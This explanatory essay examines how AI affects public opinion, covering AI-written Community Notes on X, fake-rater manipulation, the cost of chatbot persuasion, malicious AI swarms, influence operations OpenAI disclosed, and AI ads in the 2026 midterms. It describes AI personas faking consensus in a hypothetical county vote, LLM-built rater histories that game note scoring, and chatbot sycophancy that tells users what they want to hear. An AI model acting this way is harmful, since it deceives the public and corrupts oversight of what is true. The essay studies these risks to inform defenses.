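R Street estimates that X could nearly double the number of corrections it shows by directing raters to notes by writers whose notes often reach a verdict. The estimate assumes undecided notes are about as good as decided ones. In June, 54 percent of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings, so with more raters X might have shown some of them. The other 46 percent had at least ten ratings and still lacked broad agreement. Many of the unrated notes are also on posts that few people see, where a correction would do little good.

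The Community Writer saves raters' time by deleting its weaker notes. In June, it received 22 percent of all ratings and produced 52 percent of the helpful notes. Giving more weight to better raters could also reduce the number of ratings needed. The algorithm currently gives everyone equal influence on a note's score after adjusting for viewpoint. Goyal and colleagues tested a version that gives more weight to people whose past ratings, after the same adjustment, tracked the scores that notes eventually received. Using 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election, they found that this version needed 26 to 40 percent fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy on high-traffic notes. They had no independent measure of a note's quality, so they measured accuracy by how close a note's score was to the score it would get with many ratings.

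In February 2026, X also introduced collaborative notes to get more out of each contributor. When an experienced note writer flags a post, Grok drafts a note. Contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes, which Grok may use in a new version. The process can repeat until the note has gone two weeks without a change.

In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) analyzed all 19,146 versions of these notes up to early May, on 10,600 posts. Human feedback improved the notes. Grok adopted 37.7 percent of the suggestions that criticized a source and only 1.2 percent of those that expressed a value judgment. The notes' scores rose most after suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim, while suggestions from people with extreme viewpoints helped less.

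Even so, only 1.8 percent of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1 percent of ordinary AI notes and 9.0 percent of human notes over the same period. X treats each revision as a new note, which may lower the rate. But even if the 1.8 percent covers every version and each success was on a different post, only about 345 posts, or 3.3 percent, got a helpful note.

A shortage of raters is again a large part of why few collaborative notes succeeded. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, compared with 12 for AI notes and 23 for human notes. Only 40.9 percent of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second, so a better draft needed new raters. Those who took part were also more politically polarized than other raters, which makes agreement harder. Still, 76.5 percent of the posts had no other note, so the few successful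 notes mostly added corrections to posts that would otherwise have had none.

### What a note does to the spread of a post

Notes reduce sharing once they appear. In the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Isaac Slaughter and colleagues compared posts that received notes with estimates of how the same posts would have spread without them. Miller and colleagues report that reposts fell by 46 percent after a note was attached. They also cite separate research that estimated a 62 percent drop and found that notes roughly double the odds that an author deletes a misleading post.

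A note can't undo sharing that has already happened. Suppose a post would get 1,000 reposts without a note. If the note appears after 700 of them and cuts the remaining 300 by 46 percent, it prevents 138 reposts. If it appears after 300 and cuts the remaining 700 by the same percentage, it prevents 322.

ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) reports a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a helpful note, while most views come in the first few hours. AI writers can shorten the first part of this delay, the time before a note is proposed. In June, posts entered the Community Writer's largest list at a median age of about three hours, and a tenth entered within nine minutes of being posted. When the Community Writer and someone else both proposed notes on a post, the Community Writer's came first 60 percent of the time.

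Rating is harder to speed up than writing. In R Street's data, among notes that received a verdict, the median wait for it was 6.0 hours for AI-written notes and 6.3 hours for human-written ones. At those speeds, a note proposed three hours after a post would appear about nine hours after the post. That is much sooner than 15 hours, but still too late for much of the audience.

### Rated helpful and true

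Raters decide whether a note is helpful, and the algorithm has no other information about whether it is true. Notes that raters find helpful are often true as well. Wojcik and colleagues randomly assigned people to see notes or not, and found that notes chosen by the algorithm made people less likely to agree with misleading claims, by about as much as professional fact-checks do. A review of notes about COVID-19 vaccines, cited by Miller and colleagues, found 97 percent of them entirely accurate. But both results date from before X admitted AI writers, and vaccines have plenty of authoritative sources.

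The algorithm can fail in two ways even if every rater is honest. It can approve a mistake that both sides share. Suppose an astronaut correctly posts that nobody can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon, and a note "corrects" this by citing a travel website. Democrats and Republicans have heard the same myth, so both might find the note helpful. The algorithm can also withhold a true correction because one side rejects it. If a party leader lies about a crime and their supporters believe the lie, the note that refutes it may end up like Note A.

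Li and Bakker's data show which qualities earned the AI notes better ratings. Among people who found a note at least somewhat helpful, 58.2 percent praised the sources in AI notes, compared with 51.2 percent for human notes. Critics were less likely to call AI notes argumentative or biased, but about as likely to call them incorrect (24.0 percent for AI notes and 22.6 percent for human ones). These are only raters' opinions, but they don't suggest that the AI notes earned better ratings by being more accurate.

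Good sources and a neutral tone make a note more useful, but they are weaker signs of care when an LLM can produce them. The risk of misleading raters grows when developers train AI writers on past ratings, as X did with one of its two drafting models. This training rewards whatever raters approve of, including stylistic habits unrelated to accuracy.

Some parts of the Community Writer favor truth. One check takes screenshots of a post and of the pages a note cites, and rejects the note if the sources don't support it. For instance, a note saying a video is old footage must link to a page showing the same video. Raters can follow the links too, and an AI writer that often gets things wrong may lose their approval and most of its daily quota. How well this works depends on how many raters check the evidence before they vote.

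Weighting raters by their track record has a similar limitation. It gives more influence to people who agree with the eventual consensus, so someone who correctly rejects a popular but mistaken note would lose influence.

### Organized and fake raters

Cross-party voting makes manipulation harder, but people have organized to influence the votes. The Tow Center describes one case in Columbia Journalism Review. An X account called Shadow of Ezra made an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine, and a note refuting it reached helpful status in about three hours. The account's operator then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and about a day later it lost that status. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused the change, but the Tow Center found at least 20 similar appeals by Shadow of Ezra and another channel.

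These appeals went to real followers, whose past ratings may already mark them as partisan. If so, the algorithm predicts that they will dislike such a note and gives their votes less weight. New accounts may be more useful to a manipulator. Goyal and colleagues point out that the algorithm treats a rater with little history as having a viewpoint near zero. A fake account can therefore look neutral, and the score is designed to reward approval from across the spectrum.

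In the earlier example, Note B had 100 ratings and a score of about 0.45. If seven new accounts all rated it "not helpful," they would add seven adjusted ratings of −0.35. The score would fall to (45 − 2.45) / 108, or about 0.39, and X would stop showing the note. The real system has more safeguards than this simple version. For instance, X requires contributors to have an established account with a verified phone number, so each fake rater takes some effort to create.

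Goyal and colleagues simulated coordinated attacks on real notes, and their weighted version of the algorithm substantially reduced the damage. Accounts that voted along party lines, at random or always the same way lost influence. But the researchers do not claim that it would stop every strategic attacker. Fake accounts could first rate hundreds of uncontroversial notes sensibly, then vote together on the one their operator cares about. Building such a record by hand would take many hours, but an LLM could do it for almost nothing.

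## Reaching an audience: paid contact, fake crowds and recorded campaigns

A Community Note reaches the people who see the post it corrects, but most arguments start without an audience. An LLM can write a thousand persuasive messages for a few dollars, but they can't change anyone's beliefs until someone reads them. A campaign can pay to reach people or publish in an outlet that already has readers, and a dishonest one can also use fake accounts to make its view look popular.

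### What it costs to start a conversation

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated the cost of changing one voter's mind with a chatbot and with a campaign video. They expressed the result as a cost per vote, although their experiments measured support for policies, not candidates.

Two experiments measured persuasion among people paid to take part. In the first, with 5,198 Americans, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained five weeks later. The second compared a newer Claude model with real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues, and the chatbot again had no advantage.

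The researchers then added the cost of exposure. For the video, they used the price of YouTube ads that viewers can't skip, which campaign professionals put at about $50 per 1,000 views, or 5 cents a view. People at home are less attentive than paid participants, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain outside the experiment. The median answer was 14 percent, but the researchers used the lowest, 1 percent, which reduced the lasting effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05, or one person in 2,000. At 5 cents a view, reaching 2,000 people costs $100.

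For the chatbot, they went out and recruited people:

| How people were recruited | Cost per conversation | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|
| Meta ads | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta ads offering $1 to chat | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a site that pays people to take surveys | $2.39 | $48 |

The researchers kept the full 5-point effect here, so one conversation in 20 changes a mind and a vote costs 20 times as much as a conversation. Although the ads offered $1, only 102 of the 8,253 people they reached typed at least one statement to the chatbot, and only 73, fewer than 1 in 100, typed at least two. If only those 73 count as real conversations, the cost per vote rises from $53 to about $73.

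The chatbot looks cheaper than the video mainly because the researchers discounted the video's effect by 99 percent and didn't discount the chatbot's at all. If both kept 14 percent of their effect, as the median expert estimated, a vote would cost about $7 by video and between $340 and $530 by chatbot. That comparison is probably unfair to the chatbot, since people who choose to chat are likely to pay more attention than people waiting for a YouTube video to start. But to beat even the $100 estimate for the video, the chatbot would have to keep between half and three-quarters of its laboratory effect, depending on how the campaign found people to chat with. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and when they compared transcripts, people from Prolific seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who had come through Meta.

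They also conclude that chatbot persuasion is hard to scale. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for an estimated 5,500 votes. Showing the Meta ad to 130 million adults would produce about 57,000. However, that is 4.4 votes for every 10,000 people who see the ad, close to their estimate of 5 for YouTube, and only Prolific is limited by a small number of users.

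The estimates are more useful for showing what contact costs. In the first Meta campaign, the model accounted for about 5 cents of the $3.68 and advertising for the rest. If AI were free, the cost per vote would fall from $74 to about $73.

When contact is expensive for both sides, a manipulator also saves little by skipping fact-checks. At ClaimCheck's running cost, checking every claim in a maximally persuasive conversation costs about 23 cents, which would raise the price of a conversation from $3.68 to $3.91. Skipping the checks therefore saves only 6 percent. In the invented city water example, the health agency became the cheaper side once exposure cost more than $3 a person, and the first Meta campaign paid about $3.63. That example assumed that true arguments persuade better than false ones, which experiments have found in some conditions but not others.

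### Whether supply or demand limits misinformation

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made a more general argument of this kind in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023). They pointed out that the internet already held far more misinformation than anyone could read, yet most people saw little of it. Those who saw a lot tended to seek it out because it suited their politics or their distrust of institutions. If demand limits how much misinformation people read, extra supply mostly competes with existing misinformation for the same readers.

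Simon and Altay returned to the subject after the 2024 elections in *Don't Panic Yet*, a long essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. A shorter version, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections*, argues that AI's influence on election results is smaller than people have thought, partly because persuading large numbers of people is hard with any technology.

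Some of the best evidence for this view predates generative AI. In 2016, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization, ran a large network of fake accounts on Twitter. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the network's content, and that the content had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues, who are themselves worried about AI propaganda, add that the agency may also have wanted to spread distrust, which measures of opinion and turnout could miss.

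More recent evidence mostly supports the same conclusion. Fewer than 1 in 100 people accepted a dollar to have a real conversation with a political chatbot. Few people seek political persuasion from chatbots on their own, either. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8 percent of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. It also describes research by Jonathan Nagler of New York University, who found that 5 to 18 percent of the queries in his Grok and ChatGPT datasets were political. Most of those were requests for plain facts, such as the date of the election.

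The argument, often used to reassure people, also applies to the truth. Corrections need attention, and the people who most need them are often the least interested. If demand is the main limit, cheap AI should change public beliefs less than the laboratory results suggest, whether toward the truth or away from it.

The weak point is that attention is very uneven. Most false posts reach few people and a few reach a huge audience, so a campaign can improve its odds by posting more of them. Suppose each fabricated video has a 1 in 1,000 chance of spreading widely. A studio that can afford to make 20 videos has a 2 percent chance of at least one success, while an operator who makes 2,000 with AI has an 86 percent chance. The fake accusation against James Talarico, which more than 850,000 people viewed in a day, is an example of a success. Simon and his co-authors could reply that the people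 who watched it would otherwise have watched some other attack on him. That may be true of an old rumor, but a new accusation during early voting could reach people who were not looking for one.

Demand, which is assumed to be fixed in this argument, can also change. People want to know what others think, and they take a claim more seriously when it seems to have wide support. An operator who can fake that support might create some of the demand.

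### How a swarm would work

Schroeder and colleagues call the tool for this a malicious AI swarm. They define it as a group of AI-controlled accounts that keep their identities and memories over time, pursue a shared goal in varied words, adapt to how people respond, need little human supervision, and can work across several platforms. The paper's 22 authors include Pennycook and Rand, who also worked on the 2024 debunking experiments.

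In an invented example, a county is about to vote on a wind farm, and one operator runs 200 accounts. For months they post about gardening, football and their children, and local people begin to follow them. Then an account with conservative posts mentions a cousin who can't sleep near a turbine, and an account with liberal posts posts concerns about birds. The operator's other accounts like these posts and add stories. Software tracks which complaints get the most replies from real residents, and the accounts repeat those in new words. A resident who sees people from both parties complaining may conclude that the whole county has doubts.

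Synthetic consensus is the false appearance that many independent people agree. It works because real agreement is good evidence. Suppose a resident thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each neighbor judges such claims correctly 60 percent of the time. One neighbor's support raises the chance that the claim is true from 50 to 60 percent, which multiplies the odds by 1.5. If ten neighbors who reached their views independently all support it, the odds rise to about 58 to 1, a 98 percent chance. But if one operator controls all ten accounts and would have promoted the claim whether or not it was true, their support is not evidence, and the chance is still 50 percent. A resident who mistakes the accounts for independent neighbors will still arrive at 98 percent, by sound reasoning from a false premise.

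Older bot networks were easier for investigators to find because their accounts posted the same words at the same times, which independent people rarely do. An LLM can give every account its own style, schedule and history. It also removes much of the labor that limited the Internet Research Agency, whose staff had to write and adjust posts by hand.

Schroeder and colleagues doubt that well-meaning swarms could counter malicious ones, for two reasons. Social media often rewards outrage, fear and group loyalty, which manipulators use more freely, and honest groups can't impersonate people without becoming dishonest themselves. In Alexander's terms, a fake crowd is an asymmetric weapon that favors whoever is willing to deceive. An operator can fake agreement with a true claim as well as a false one, and the crowd looks equally convincing either way, so it doesn't help the public tell which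 claims are true.

### What has been observed

Much of the paper is a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues write that a single adversary could run thousands of personas, and that swarms may test millions of small variations on a message and could harass journalists and politicians until they leave public life. They also suggest that coordinated efforts to cast doubt on courts or election officials might make people more willing to accept a postponed election. They consider these harms most likely on platforms that reward engagement and know little about who is behind an account, and think a move toward smaller communities or trusted news outlets could reduce them.

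The paper's observed cases are less dramatic. Deepfakes appeared during the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and fabricated news sites have entered political debates. The Pravda network, which aims its false stories at chatbots, has copied its articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. In laboratory experiments, AI has changed people's beliefs. The paper gives no example of a campaign that meets its full definition of a swarm, and none in which synthetic consensus measurably changed public opinion.

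The lack of recorded swarms is weak evidence that none exist, because a convincing one would be hard to recognize. It also means nobody has measured how well they work. Real residents might ignore the 200 accounts, or test whether they are real by asking for details such as which street the cousin lives on.

### Defenses and their costs

Schroeder and colleagues don't expect any defense to stop every swarm. Their aim is to make swarms more expensive to run and more likely to be caught. Most of their proposals would also impose costs on other people:

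| Defense | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|
| Constant monitoring for accounts that behave in suspiciously coordinated ways | Real grassroots movements also act together, and swarms can learn to imitate them |
| Optional "AI shields" that label or hide likely swarm posts | A swarm could report its opponents' posts as fake |
| Stronger proof that a real person controls an account | Millions of people lack identification, biometric checks threaten privacy, and dissidents may need anonymity |
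| Openly labeled AI agents that answer manipulation | A government could use them against its critics, and too many would drown out human voices |
| Denying advertising revenue to fake engagement | Platforms profit from inflated engagement, so they may not do this voluntarily |

They also propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, nonprofits and international bodies that would collect evidence and publish verified reports of incidents, giving regulators a shared set of facts to act on.

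The monitoring would look at how accounts behave and who controls them, not at whether their claims are true, so nobody would have to decide what is true. It would also catch a swarm that used only accurate statements. But it would do nothing about politicians who lie under their own names, and those politicians would have to pass any law requiring the monitoring. According to the paper, domestic political elites are often among the most prolific sources of misleading information.

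One of the simpler ideas is to charge a small fee for each account. At $1 a month, an ordinary user would pay $12 a year and an operator with 10,000 accounts would pay $120,000. A government could afford that, but many smaller operators could not. The fee would partly restore the cost that AI removed, and it would fall mainly on people who run many accounts.

### Disclosed influence operations

AI companies can observe some campaigns because the operators use their products. The operations OpenAI has disclosed show how hard it is to build an audience from nothing. One Iranian operation used OpenAI's models to write posts for X, where one of its accounts followed 895 others but had only 157 followers in January 2025. Its posts typically got fewer than ten likes, replies or shares, if any. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of 2 on the Breakout Scale, which rates the impact of influence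 operations from 1 to 6. That rating means the operation was active on several platforms, but there was no evidence that real people picked up or widely shared its content.

OpenAI (2025) reports that Stop News, a Russian operation, used the models behind ChatGPT to write text for social media and for websites that posed as news outlets in Africa and the UK. The operators seem to have made their videos with other companies' AI tools, though OpenAI could not confirm which ones. A ban by one company therefore takes away only some of the tools such an operation uses.

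Some operations join arguments that real people are already having. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that the company banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably came from China. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who asked ChatGPT for comments blaming data centers for higher electricity prices and saying ordinary households would pay. Accounts on X that were probably fake posted the comments with links to genuine news stories about electricity auctions.

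Those posts misled readers about who was speaking. A fact-checker might have found little to correct in their content, since many real Americans make the same complaint in good faith. This is a small version of what Schroeder and colleagues fear, although nothing suggests that these accounts had the memory or independence of a swarm. OpenAI has its own interest in the subject because it depends on data centers. Its evidence about the accounts may be sound, but the disclosure is not a reason to dismiss everyone who worries about electricity prices.

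In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed another Iranian operation, which had offered almost 100 fabricated stories to real outlets. An outlet that accepts a story supplies readers, which the account with 157 followers lacked, and lends the story its reputation. At the average price in the tests by Huang and colleagues, 100 false articles would cost about $1.45 to write. Even if outlets published only three of them, the operation could reach a larger audience than it would through years of posting from unknown accounts.

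Editors are also well placed to stop it. One editor's check protects every reader of the outlet, and the AI agent in the same tests checked an article for about 18 cents. Editors have more reason to check than any single reader does, because their reputations are at stake. The outlets most at risk have few staff and a constant need for free material, and their editors may still take a fluent, well-organized article as a sign of a careful reporter.

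These disclosures can't show how influence operations perform in general, because OpenAI reports only the operations it catches using its models. It misses operators who run an open model on their own computers and those skilled enough to stay hidden. The failures are real, but they may come disproportionately from careless operators.

### AI-made advertising in the 2026 midterms

Legitimate campaigns can avoid the audience problem by paying for airtime. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks American political advertising, counted the ads in the 2026 midterm campaign that used AI-generated or AI-enhanced material:

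| Date of count | AI-made ads | Estimated spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million |
| Early September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| Mid-October 2026 | 220 | At least $137 million |

The first two counts come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), and the third comes from Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026). After the election, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) gave a higher total and said it was more than 3,000 times the amount for 2024. That implies a 2024 total of at most about $62,000, so low that it may partly reflect how few AI-made ads anyone had identified.

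In October, spending averaged about $620,000 per ad in the count. Nearly all of that would have gone to showing the ads on television, streaming services and websites, and that price doesn't fall when AI makes footage cheaper to produce. The $137 million spent on AI-made ads was also only about 2 percent of all ad spending for the election cycle, which the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put at more than $7 billion by late October.

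The true share is higher by an unknown amount, because the Wesleyan Media Project finds AI-made ads through news reports, disclaimers, the advertising tracker AdImpact and its staff's observations, and it warns that many others escape notice. No federal rule requires campaigns to disclose AI in their ads. In the September count, 69 percent of the ads, accounting for 78 percent of the spending, had no disclaimer. In *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Ridout and Franz (2026), two of the project's directors, link the missing disclaimers to the patchwork of state laws. By June, at least 29 states had banned or restricted AI in campaign ads, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026).

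Republican candidates and groups supporting them sponsored 80 percent of the ads in the September count, and pro-Democratic sponsors accounted for 11 percent. These figures measure the use of AI, not dishonesty, because AI can be used to draw a cartoon or fill in a background, and ads made without AI can be deceptive.

Some of the ads did show an opponent making speeches he never gave. PolitiFact describes a series of these by the group Citizens for Sanity, featuring a lifelike Talarico. In one, he calls Jesus a radical feminist while a woman hurries her children past. A viewer may recognize this as mockery or take it for an exaggeration of something he really said. Separate true-or-false checks don't handle such an ad well, because its makers could call it satire and still hope that some people believe it.

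### Effects on voters

Early reviews found little sign that the ads worked. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, a report for NPR, Javaid (2026) reports that Republican strategists said after heavy losses that campaigns were still learning how to use AI. Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won his Senate race in Texas.

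An election result can't settle the question. Suppose a candidate wins by 3 points, and AI-made attacks reduce his margin by half a point. Without them he would have won by 3.5, but no one can observe that result. Losses by the party that used AI most aren't good evidence either, because the president's party usually does badly in midterms. Campaigns also choose where to run their ads, often in the closest races, so comparing places with and without the ads would mix up the effect of the ads with the reasons for buying them.

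Random assignment could solve this, but the effects may be too small to detect. Suppose an ad moves opinion by 0.05 percentage points, as Chen and colleagues assumed for a YouTube video. On a question that divides people about evenly, a simple experiment would need about 16 million people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that effect. If the effect were 0.7 points, as the median expert's answer implies, about 80,000 in each group would be enough. Finding no detectable effect therefore doesn't rule out an effect that matters in a very close race, since 0.05 points is 4,000 people in a state with 8 million voters.

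Researchers also have trouble finding out who saw what. In an account published by Brookings, New York University researchers say that social media companies have increasingly cut academics off from their data. They responded by building an archive of political uses of AI with the help of a professional association of campaign consultants. The archive can record how campaigns use AI, including ordinary uses that never make the news, but it can't show what a voter would have believed if campaigns hadn't used it. According to Bode and Groome, basic questions about how well the technology works were still open when specialists met at Georgetown University days before the midterms.

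The damage may also show up in public trust rather than in votes. Nate Persily of Stanford, quoted in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), says that Americans are losing faith in elite institutions to tell them what is true, and that AI makes this worse. Voters who expect fakes may also start to dismiss genuine recordings. A politician caught on video can then claim, with no effort, that the video is fake. This would make it harder for public debate to reach the truth even if no fake ever persuaded anyone, because honest evidence would be less convincing.

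Warnings about AI can add to the same distrust. In a Marist survey cited by FiftyPlusOne, 85 percent of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. *Don't Panic Yet* argues that alarm about AI and elections could reduce trust in democracy, and Schroeder and colleagues note that some operators may welcome exposure, since news of a fake campaign can cause as much confusion as the campaign. Keeping quiet about real operations would leave people unprotected, but disclosures need to include how many people an operation reached as well as what it tried to do, because a small number, such as the Iranian account's 157 followers, makes an operation much less frightening.

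## Whether everyday chatbot use moves opinion toward expert views

Most people encounter AI by asking a chatbot their own questions, such as whether rent control works, rather than through political campaigns. If the answers lean toward expert views, everyday use could make public beliefs more accurate without anyone trying to persuade.

### The argument for convergence

The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, distinguishes diverging from converging media. Diverging media expose people to more varied accounts of the world, so their beliefs spread out. The printing press did this in the 16th century by spreading Protestant ideas and letting readers compare contradictory texts. Social media does it by showing each user a different feed. Converging media, such as network television, have the opposite effect. In the mid-1960s, 90 percent of the American televisions in use at dinnertime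 showed one of three evening newscasts.

Matthews expects LLMs to work more like network television, because developers train them on very similar text and the models give much the same answer to anyone who asks without adding context. After an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, X users asked Grok whether she had been trying to run the agent over. Grok said she had not, although many conservatives in the discussion wanted a different answer. Matthews found that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers.

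The philosopher Dan Williams argued in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (March 2026) that this convergence is toward expert views. In his account, social media shifted influence from experts to the public, and LLMs are giving some of it back. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI companies hope to profit by selling expert-level intelligence, so partisan or false answers make their product worse. He adds that false answers also expose the companies to lawsuits and bad publicity.

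Williams thinks chatbots may spread expert opinion better than experts do. They can spend an hour answering one person's particular doubts about a vaccine without getting tired. They are also polite, whereas a human expert can seem condescending, and people may reject good information because accepting it feels like losing status.

According to Hvylya, a news site that summarized the essay, Williams calls his argument "highly speculative" and says it rests mostly on his own heavy use of LLMs. He expects only a marginal effect, and thinks that bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would reduce right-wing populism much more.

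The economics blogger Noah Smith gives another reason to expect convergence, in an essay that Asia Times republished. A Democrat mostly talks about politics with other Democrats, but a chatbot is trained on writing by supporters of both parties, so it pulls each user's views toward something like the national average.

That prediction differs from Williams's. Suppose 60 percent of the public favors a tariff that 90 percent of economists oppose. A chatbot that reflects the average of what people write would lean slightly in favor, while one that reflects expert opinion would lean strongly against. Either would bring partisans closer together, but only the second would bring them closer to the experts.

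### Burn-Murdoch's simulation

The best-known test of the argument is data journalist John Burn-Murdoch's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, published in the *Financial Times* on March 28, 2026. He had each chatbot discuss 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans, several times each with users simulated by LLMs. Half of these users revealed nothing about their politics, while each of the others had a persona based on a real American's beliefs. Hvylya explains that Burn-Murdoch matched simulated users to chatbots using polling on which chatbots each party's supporters prefer.

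All the chatbots he reported on nudged people away from the extremes. Grok guided conversations toward the center-right, which moved most people to the right but committed conservatives toward the center. GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek guided them toward the center-left by similar amounts. The chatbots almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or about vaccines and autism, which are more common among people who post on social media than in the general population.

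James Rosen-Birch, an organizational scientist writing in UnHerd (2026), objected to how Burn-Murdoch turned the chatbots' answers into changes of opinion. By his account, no one measured a change. Burn-Murdoch calculated it:

new opinion = 0.8 × user's starting opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's answer

On a scale from 0 (far left) to 100 (far right), if a chatbot always answers 45, a user who starts at 5 ends at 13, and one who starts at 95 ends at 85. The gap between them shrinks from 90 points to 72. The formula guarantees that any chatbot that gives both users the same answer will shrink the gap by a fifth, even if that answer is extreme.

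The chatbots could still have failed the test by flattering users. If they had answered 5 to the first user and 95 to the second, neither user's position would have moved. Burn-Murdoch's result is therefore evidence about what chatbots say to people with different politics, but not about how people respond.

Rosen-Birch's criticism of the 20 percent weight is sound. Burn-Murdoch justified it with the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which researchers told LLMs to persuade people and the conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points on average. With a 20 percent weight, a user who starts 50 points away from the chatbot moves 10 points, so the formula gives an ordinary answer about as much influence as a deliberate attempt at persuasion. The formula also ignores how much such effects fade. A smaller weight would shrink the estimated nudges but not reverse their direction.

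He also doubts that one LLM's effect on another can stand in for its effect on a person. This is less of a problem because the formula replaced the simulated users' reactions, but those users still wrote the messages the chatbots answered. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) had 18 LLMs predict the policy opinions of real respondents to the same survey series. The models did poorly on subgroups, and their predictions depended heavily on how the researchers worded the instructions. A simulated hardliner may therefore argue differently from a real one and get a different reply from the chatbot.

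The analysis does address sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, although Rosen-Birch claims it doesn't. Burn-Murdoch reports that even when told a user's politics, the chatbots moved hardliners on both sides away from the extremes. However, giving a chatbot a user persona in one conversation is a milder test than having it draw on its memory of months of a user's complaints about the other party.

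### Moderate answers and expert answers

A blogger at From Arse to Elbow noted in *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026) that most Americans appear left of center in Burn-Murdoch's charts, with many at the far left. After an exchange with him, the blogger concluded that the survey questions exaggerate differences between the parties, and that the "far left" position was roughly Barack Obama's. If so, some of the movement away from the extremes was away from ordinary Democratic views.

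The blogger also points out that moderate and expert opinions are not the same. On climate change, for example, news organizations that gave equal time to scientists and skeptics were moderate but misrepresented the science. Many survey questions, such as how much to spend on welfare, depend on values that expertise can't settle. The chatbots' rejection of conspiracy theories is better evidence that they spread accurate beliefs, because those theories are false and the result doesn't depend on the formula.

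Chatbots may also seem moderate because they favor whatever already exists. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a test in which six chatbots supported a policy about 70 percent of the time when the researchers presented it as existing, but only about 34 percent when the researchers presented the same trade-off as new. The 36-point gap suggests that the chatbots were not simply reporting what experts think of the trade-off, although there can be good reasons to keep an existing policy, since change costs money and can have unexpected effects. The chatbots showed no clear bias of this kind about recipes or home heating.

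### Advertising and flattery

Williams's argument depends on companies continuing to profit from accuracy. In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse* (2026), Northwestern University professors William Brady and Eli Finkel expect advertising to change that. They argue that Facebook and Twitter polarized people unintentionally. The companies earned money from attention, so they built feeds that held it, and angry posts about the other side held it best. A chatbot company that sells advertising has a similar reason to keep people talking, and people enjoy talking to someone who agrees with them.

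OpenAI began showing ads to free users of ChatGPT in February 2026. Within six weeks, the ads were generating more than $100 million in annualized revenue from over 600 advertisers. OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Brady and Finkel reply that the danger is a company gradually choosing designs that lengthen conversations, not an advertiser editing an answer.

The incentive was small at first. The advertisements reached hundreds of millions of people, so $100 million a year was at most about 50 cents per person. A subscriber pays $20 a month, or $240 a year, and the security researcher Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue in *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) that companies need to build trust to keep people paying. The incentive could strengthen as advertising grows, especially for the free versions that most people use.

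Advertising does not always polarize, since it also paid for network television, Matthews's main example of a medium that brings opinions closer together. Each network wanted the largest possible audience and had to show everyone the same program, so it avoided views that would drive many people away. Social media and chatbots can both show each user something different, which makes Brady and Finkel's comparison of chatbots to social media more convincing than a comparison to television.

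Rathje and colleagues reported in 2025 that sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and made them overconfident, a result that later work such as *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites. If a chatbot agrees with a conservative and then with a liberal, both can become more confident, and their views can move further apart instead of converging.

Brady and Finkel also note that the successful debunking experiments used chatbots that researchers had told to challenge people. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot for help with a post claiming that an election was stolen has given it a different task. Burn-Murdoch's results suggest that chatbots usually won't endorse such a claim, but his simulation did not include months of conversation with a user who rewards agreement. Matthews says sycophancy is his biggest doubt about his theory. He suspects, but is not sure, that it leads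 to delusions only in a minority of users after very long conversations, and that the threat of large payouts to people it harms will push companies to reduce it.

### What real users do over time

Researchers could test Williams's argument directly by changing how much people use chatbots and measuring how their beliefs change. For instance, they could give a random half of 10,000 people a free subscription for a year and survey everyone every few months on questions with known answers. No published experiment appears to have done this with everyday use. Such an experiment would also be hard to run now, because many people in the control group would use free chatbots anyway.

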